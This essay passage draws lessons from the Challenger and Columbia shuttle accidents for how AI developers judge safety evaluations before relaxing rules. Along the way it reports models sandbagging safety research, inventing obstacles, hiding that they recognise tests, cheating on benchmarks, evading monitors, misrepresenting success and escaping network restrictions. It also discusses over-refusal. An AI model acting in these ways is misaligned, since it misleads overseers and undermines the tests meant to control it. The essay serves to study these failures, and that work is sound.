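That night, the participants compared the seven past flights on which heat had damaged the rings between segments. The temperatures of these flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F, and the damage showed no clear trend with temperature, partly because the warmest flight had two damaged rings. The participants left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights contained no information about temperature. In *Challenger*, Cherry reproduces the chart with and without the undamaged flights.

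| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

One of the 20 warmer flights lost its boosters at sea, so engineers inspected the rings from 23 flights. The four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of this would be 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or about 1 in 250. Nobody could have seen this pattern without comparing the damaged flights with the undamaged ones.

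In a 1989 article, the source of Cherry's charts, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reanalysed the 23 flights. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F.

The 13% is uncertain because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any previous launch. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* estimated a 95% chance that the first ring in any given joint would erode at 31°F, but with a 90% confidence interval from 50% to 100%. It could not estimate from the flight record how often the second ring would then fail, because no second ring had failed in flight. According to a U.S. House of Representatives report, Thiokol later estimated that the failed joint was only 16°F, so the true risk may have been higher than the estimates for 31°F.

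NASA could have postponed the flight without a precise figure. The launch director had not heard about the engineers' advice, and he told the Commission that he would have waited for 53°F if he had. NASA had long been wary of calculating such figures. *The Challenger Disaster* (IEEE Spectrum, 1989) quotes the agency's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

### Columbia and the foam

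The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found a similar history with the insulating foam on the shuttle's fuel tank. NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle, yet foam came off on the first flight and most later ones. NASA at first treated this as a serious anomaly, but as shuttles kept landing with repairable damage, managers came to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem and an accepted risk.

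In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. NASA did not classify this as an in-flight anomaly, and it put off the deadline for explaining it until after two more missions. The second was Columbia's, and about 82 seconds after launch, foam struck its left wing. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue them, partly because they believed foam could not do serious harm. Months after the accident, in a test NASA could have run years earlier, investigators fired foam at a panel from the edge of a shuttle wing and made a hole about 16 inches across.

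The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) records that in 1988, 15 years before Columbia was lost, the head of NASA's mission-safety office and some astronauts were concerned about the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The fatal damage to Columbia was to the wing's leading edge, which had a different covering, so they had not predicted this particular accident.

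### Whether anyone broke the rules

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). A group sees a sign of danger, studies it and formally decides the risk is acceptable. That decision becomes the standard for judging the next sign, so slightly worse damage looks like a small step, even if it would have alarmed everyone at the start. Vaughan argued that most of the managers were following NASA's procedures and believed they were being careful.

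The Commission blamed the managers more directly. According to the Marshall history *Power to Explore*, the Commission concluded that they knew or should have known that the joints were dangerous, and failed to tell senior officials or act promptly. It also found that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself.

Some of the Commission's own evidence supports Vaughan. Managers obtained a signed waiver for the joint, and the formal reviews before Challenger's launch took place as planned. In August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters in detail on the erosion, and the shuttle kept flying. But NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and it did not. Vaughan's account better explains the slow acceptance of erosion, but the Commission's is a better fit for the last six months before the launch.

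Drift is not a complete excuse, though. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer working in the same system, warned his managers in writing in July 1985 that a joint failure could cause "loss of human life", and they could have acted on the warning. Still, if Vaughan is even partly right, punishing people who break rules would not have been enough, because NASA's procedures allowed each exception to become the next standard.

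### Checks that might have worked, and AI developers

NASA already had a better system for the shuttle's flight software. Feynman describes an independent group that tested the software as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error as very serious even though it had harmed nobody. A similar group for the boosters could have counted any erosion as a failure and asked Thiokol to show that the joint worked at 31°F. It would have needed the power to stop a launch. It would also have needed protection from budget cuts, since managers had recently suggested reducing the software tests as unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

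NASA could also have required someone outside the booster project to approve each waiver of the launch constraint. Senior managers would then have had six chances to ask why the problem was still there. Making a chart of all the flights would have taken almost no work.

Feynman thought the underlying problem was the schedule. When engineers could not meet the original criteria fast enough, officials altered them "so that flights may still be certified in time", often with arguments that sounded logical. AI developers with launch dates face the same temptation to alter their criteria.

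For example, Anthropic reported no evidence of misuse from the months when its classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations. It did not conclude that the classifiers were unnecessary, but a company in a hurry might have. That conclusion would repeat NASA's mistake, because contractors are a small, selected group and Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Similarly, a developer that studies only the conversations its monitors flagged can't tell what makes dangerous ones more likely.

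When a model got past its network restrictions in September 2026, OpenAI paused training. Unlike NASA, it did not take the limited damage as a sign that its other safeguards were good enough.

In some ways, AI developers have a harder job than NASA did. NASA's engineers knew that a properly working O-ring should have no erosion, but nobody knows what share of harmful requests a properly working model should let through. A developer may also never find out that someone used its model to plan an attack, while NASA was certain to notice the loss of a shuttle.

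## When an evaluation result is strong enough to change a rule

AI developers have no agreed standard for their own tests comparable to the FAA's engine shutdown rates, but research from late 2026 gives a fairly clear idea of what one should contain. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading an AI safety evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what the testers measured and what claims those measurements support.

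Changing a rule because of an evaluation result requires a large claim, that a few hundred test runs represent everything a model will do after release. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind such claims. One bad assumption can make a result useless. For example, if a test measured the wrong thing, its result is no use even if the test was large and outsiders checked it.

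### Testing for the danger in the rule

The rule prohibited flattery, but OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o measured what users liked. Safety tests that count refusals can go wrong in a similar way. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". A model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals but leave people in crisis without help. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic counts such a refusal as a failure.

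Single-question tests can also miss the danger, because people often get harmful information by escalating gradually. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari gives Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless even when the whole conversation makes the scam clear. Anthropic therefore simulates complete conversations and fails the model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

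A developer testing for dangerous capabilities also has to explain how the test relates to the harm. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that developers report results that often seem strong and then call the model safe, usually without explaining why the results indicate safety. If a model beats most biologists on a written test, the company may still be right that the model couldn't help anyone make a weapon, but the company should explain why.

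### Drawing out the model's full ability

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. Small choices by testers can also lower a model's score considerably.

*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, describes a test in which OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the tasks were presented as safety research and about 16% when they were presented as capabilities work. A tester who used only the safety description would have underestimated Astra's ability by more than a third.

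OpenAI had first noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In most of those sessions, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the model may have found the tasks suspicious but not wanted to refuse them openly. The motive hardly matters for measuring ability, since the score is too low either way.

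Developers do look for this problem. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic checked a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous capability tests for refusals and deliberate underperformance. It also admitted that it had under-elicited the model in one sabotage test, which reduced its confidence in the result. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, would respond by assuming that future models have the tested ability, which seems right when the test can't rule it out. thezvi also doubts that a model hiding its ability would always reveal this in its visible reasoning, so finding no sign of it in the transcripts is only modestly reassuring.

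One sign of good elicitation is that more effort no longer raises the score. If better prompts, extra tools or another week of work keep improving the result, the testers haven't found the model's limit, and the developer shouldn't treat their last score as that limit.

### When a model recognises the test

Models are getting better at recognising evaluations and may be saying so less often. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A developer that searches transcripts for remarks about being tested could miss most cases of evaluation awareness.

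People usually worry that a model will behave well during a test and badly afterwards. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report considers whether a model might hide its abilities to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. But OpenAI's best evidence so far suggests the opposite.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether six models respect warnings when acting as agents, and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57%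 to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones.

Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they were supposed to respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. That makes sense, because a model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction will think it should ignore the warning.

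Hsu and Arnesen also found in an experiment that telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score. Telling it the evaluation's purpose moved the score substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. So the models' guesses about the purpose probably explain at least part of the gap, though six models are a small sample and the real cases only roughly matched the test.

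OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, reports that models with better scores tended to behave better in real use. This makes the test useful for ranking models, but it doesn't show that they are safer than their scores suggest, so it doesn't justify relaxing a rule with a pass mark. Such a rule depends on the actual failure rate, and a test can get every model's rate wrong and still rank the models correctly.

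Developers also cannot assume that the error always runs in the same direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a correction that suits one model could be badly wrong for the next version.

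Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers know to trust the results less but not how to adjust them. Developers could run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and publish the difference. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between its models' behaviour in tests and in real use.

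### Faulty questions and faulty graders

A test result can also be wrong because some of the tasks are broken. Kumari notes that a model may find the answers exposed in the testing environment or have seen the questions in training. peralice used a task from TerminalBench 4.0 that had known flaws, and Fable 5.2 exploited them. OpenAI named an earlier version of TerminalBench as the proxy when it argued that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy.

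Faulty tasks can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least 60 of 100 hacking tasks. One model can solve 70% of them, but 20 tasks have graders that reject every correct solution. It scores about 56 (70% of the remaining 80), so the developer wrongly clears it. Now suppose those 20 tasks leak their answers instead. A model that could solve only half the tasks without the leaks scores 60, so the developer wrongly restricts it.

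A developer that wants to release a model has reason to look for leaked answers, since removing them lowers the score, but little reason to look for graders that are too strict. It should therefore have someone audit a random sample of passed and failed tasks, preferably before anyone knows the total score. If the auditors find faults, the developer can correct them and rescore every model.

Many tests now use another AI model as the grader. These graders may overlook harmful information, or favour longer answers or models from the same company. A grader might pass an answer because it begins with a warning, even though dangerous instructions follow. Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts, which is slow, but the experts only need to grade a sample.

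### How many runs are enough

The number of runs matters most when a developer wants to show that a failure is rare.

Suppose a model completes 100 test runs without attacking a system outside its task. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of 100 clean runs would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. At a rate of 3%, that is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of runs.

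| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

If a product has a million sessions a day, a 3% failure rate means 30,000 failures daily. Real rates can be close to that. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitors in about 2% and of misrepresenting success in about 2%, though some sessions may have had both. If a behaviour occurs in 2% of sessions, there is a 13% chance that it won't appear in any of 100 test runs.

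The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Running ten scenarios ten times each gives 100 runs but little evidence about an eleventh scenario. If the model treated 43 of the runs as a test, a cautious developer might not count them as evidence about real use. With only the other 57, the upper bound would be about 5%.

More data won't help if the testers leave out the informative part, as the engineers did the night before Challenger's launch when they left out the flights with no O-ring damage.

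### GPT-5.6 Sol and the choice of scoring rule

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software. METR counts a model as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task prohibits. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

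| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a developer had a rule requiring stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon longer than a 40-hour working week. Sol would be well under the limit if cheating counted as failure and far over it if cheating counted as success. Someone who could choose the scoring rule after seeing the results could therefore decide whether Sol needed stronger safeguards.

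METR's standard method treats cheating as failure, which is reasonable for measuring how much honest work a model can do. But finding faults in a computer system is a dangerous skill, so the same attempts might count as successes under a cybersecurity rule. A third option, excluding these attempts, removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR had fixed its scoring method beforehand, but it still needed to be free to reject the result. A developer should therefore decide in advance what would make a test invalid as well as what would count as a pass, and keep existing safeguards whenever a test is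 invalid.

Anthropic's tests for novel weapons show how a company can emphasise whichever result it likes if it hasn't said beforehand which one matters. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with the company that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2, but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. No report that teams produced with the model's help scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which is reassuring. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, nearly double the 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

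Anthropic's testing team could set the pass marks for each model in a dated document a few days before the runs begin, without a return to board approval of every test. Experts could still overrule the score afterwards, but they would have to explain why, and readers could see that they had overruled it.

### Checking by someone without a stake

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report on Sol. METR says the informal understanding was that these staff would look only for confidential information, and that the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

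In October, Anthropic went further. It gave a METR team access similar to an employee's and announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should have no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. These requirements are sensible, but Anthropic still chose the evaluators and decides what they can see. An evaluator who expects to need the same access next year has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

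Competitors could also check each other's work. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it and Anthropic had run their own safety tests on each other's models that summer and published the findings. A rival has little reason to overlook a failure, though it might hope for leniency in return. But the models were already public, so the tests came too late to affect the decision to release them.

Independent checking matters most when a company wants to loosen a rule, because the company stands to gain. If the company reports that an expensive safeguard is unnecessary, an outsider should be able to rerun the test or at least read the transcripts.

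### Whether the result fits the released model

A result also has to apply to the model the company is about to release. METR checked this carefully for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had previously found that further small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create serious risks from automated research or from a model replicating itself. It applied that finding to the new model after judging that the model was a small step, with no important changes to its architecture, its training incentives or what it could access. It also measured the new model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes.

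But several small steps can add up to a large one. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about four times as long as that. A developer that carries a result over to a later model should specify how much the model can improve before the developer needs to repeat the full test.

Results from a pre-release version may also not apply to the final one. thezvi notes that the version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested before release was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. If a stronger version fails a test, that is good evidence that the released version would fail too, but if it passes, that doesn't prove the released version has the ability.

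Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends testing both the model and the full system that people use. A test with the system's filters on can help a developer judge whether customers could misuse the product. It provides little evidence of what a thief could do with stolen weights, so it can't support relaxing the security protecting those weights.

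### Why loosening needs stronger evidence

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Its test catches 60% of models that have crossed (the test's sensitivity) and clears 90% of those that haven't (its specificity). Among 100 such models, the results would look like this.

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
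| Has crossed | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Has not crossed | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

After a positive result, the chance that the model has crossed is 12 in 20, or 60%. After a negative result, it is 8 in 80, or 10%. A positive result triples the developer's initial estimate of 20%, but a negative one only halves it, because the test misses 8 in 20 dangerous models.

Whether 10% is low enough depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that keeping safeguards on a harmless model does 1 unit of harm, through delays and blocked legitimate requests, and that dropping them from a dangerous one does 50. At a 10% chance of danger, dropping the safeguards has an expected harm of 0.10 × 50 = 5 units, compared with 0.90 × 1 = 0.9 for keeping them. The developer should keep them, even though the model passed its test and is probably harmless.

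Dropping the safeguards is better only when 50*p* is less than 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous. That means *p* must be below 1/51, or about 2%. The developer needs a much better test for a single negative result to lower *p* that far. In the table, 72 harmless models test negative, so no more than 72 ÷ 50 = 1.44 dangerous models can also test negative. The test would have to catch at least 18.56 of the 20 dangerous models, a sensitivity of about 93%.

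Tightening a rule takes much less evidence. Suppose another model has no special safeguards and only a 1% chance of having crossed the threshold. If it fails the original, weak test, that chance rises to about 6%. The failure is still probably a false alarm, but 6% is above the 2% cut-off, so the developer should add the safeguards.

Repeating a mediocre test is usually a poor substitute for building a better one, because tests by the same team are rarely independent. If poor prompting hid an ability in the first test, it may hide it in the next three. If the tests were independent and as good as the original, the chance of danger would fall from 20% to about 2.1% after three negative results and to 1% after four.

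Nobody knows the true figures. If the starting chance were 5% instead of 20%, one negative result would lower it to about 2.3%, which is almost low enough to justify dropping the safeguards. If wrongly dropping them were only 5 times as bad as keeping them, the cut-off would be 17%, and the original negative result would justify dropping them. A developer that wants to loosen a rule can therefore get the answer it wants by adjusting its guesses, without changing the test. It should publish the guesses before it sees the result, and give people a mistake would harm a say in how much worse it rates wrongly dropping the safeguards than keeping them.

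### When a safeguard does harm

The argument for being slow to loosen a rule holds only when an unnecessary safeguard does relatively little harm, which isn't always the case. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to count excessive refusals as failures alongside harmful answers.

Suppose a chatbot has a filter that ends any conversation mentioning self-harm. It keeps dangerous information from a few people but cuts off many others who wanted help. If keeping the filter when it isn't needed does twice as much harm as removing it when it is needed, the developer should remove it unless the chance that it is needed exceeds two-thirds. An evaluation result that raised this chance to 60% would not justify keeping the filter. In this case, supporters of the stricter rule need stronger evidence than its opponents do.

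Extra caution may also interfere with safety work. When OpenAI told Astra in its prompt to be careful, the gap between Astra's performance on safety research and on other work grew by half. The instruction was an experiment, not an established safeguard, but the result is a reason to test a new precaution rather than assume it can only help.

A developer should not be able to reverse the burden of proof just by claiming that a safeguard does harm. Lost revenue isn't enough. The developer should measure harm to users as carefully as the danger the safeguard is meant to prevent. It should also look for better options than removing the safeguard. The self-harm filter could let the conversation continue and offer support while still withholding information about methods. If a filter for biological weapons blocks legitimate vaccine research, the developer can exempt vetted researchers and leave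 the filter on for everyone else.
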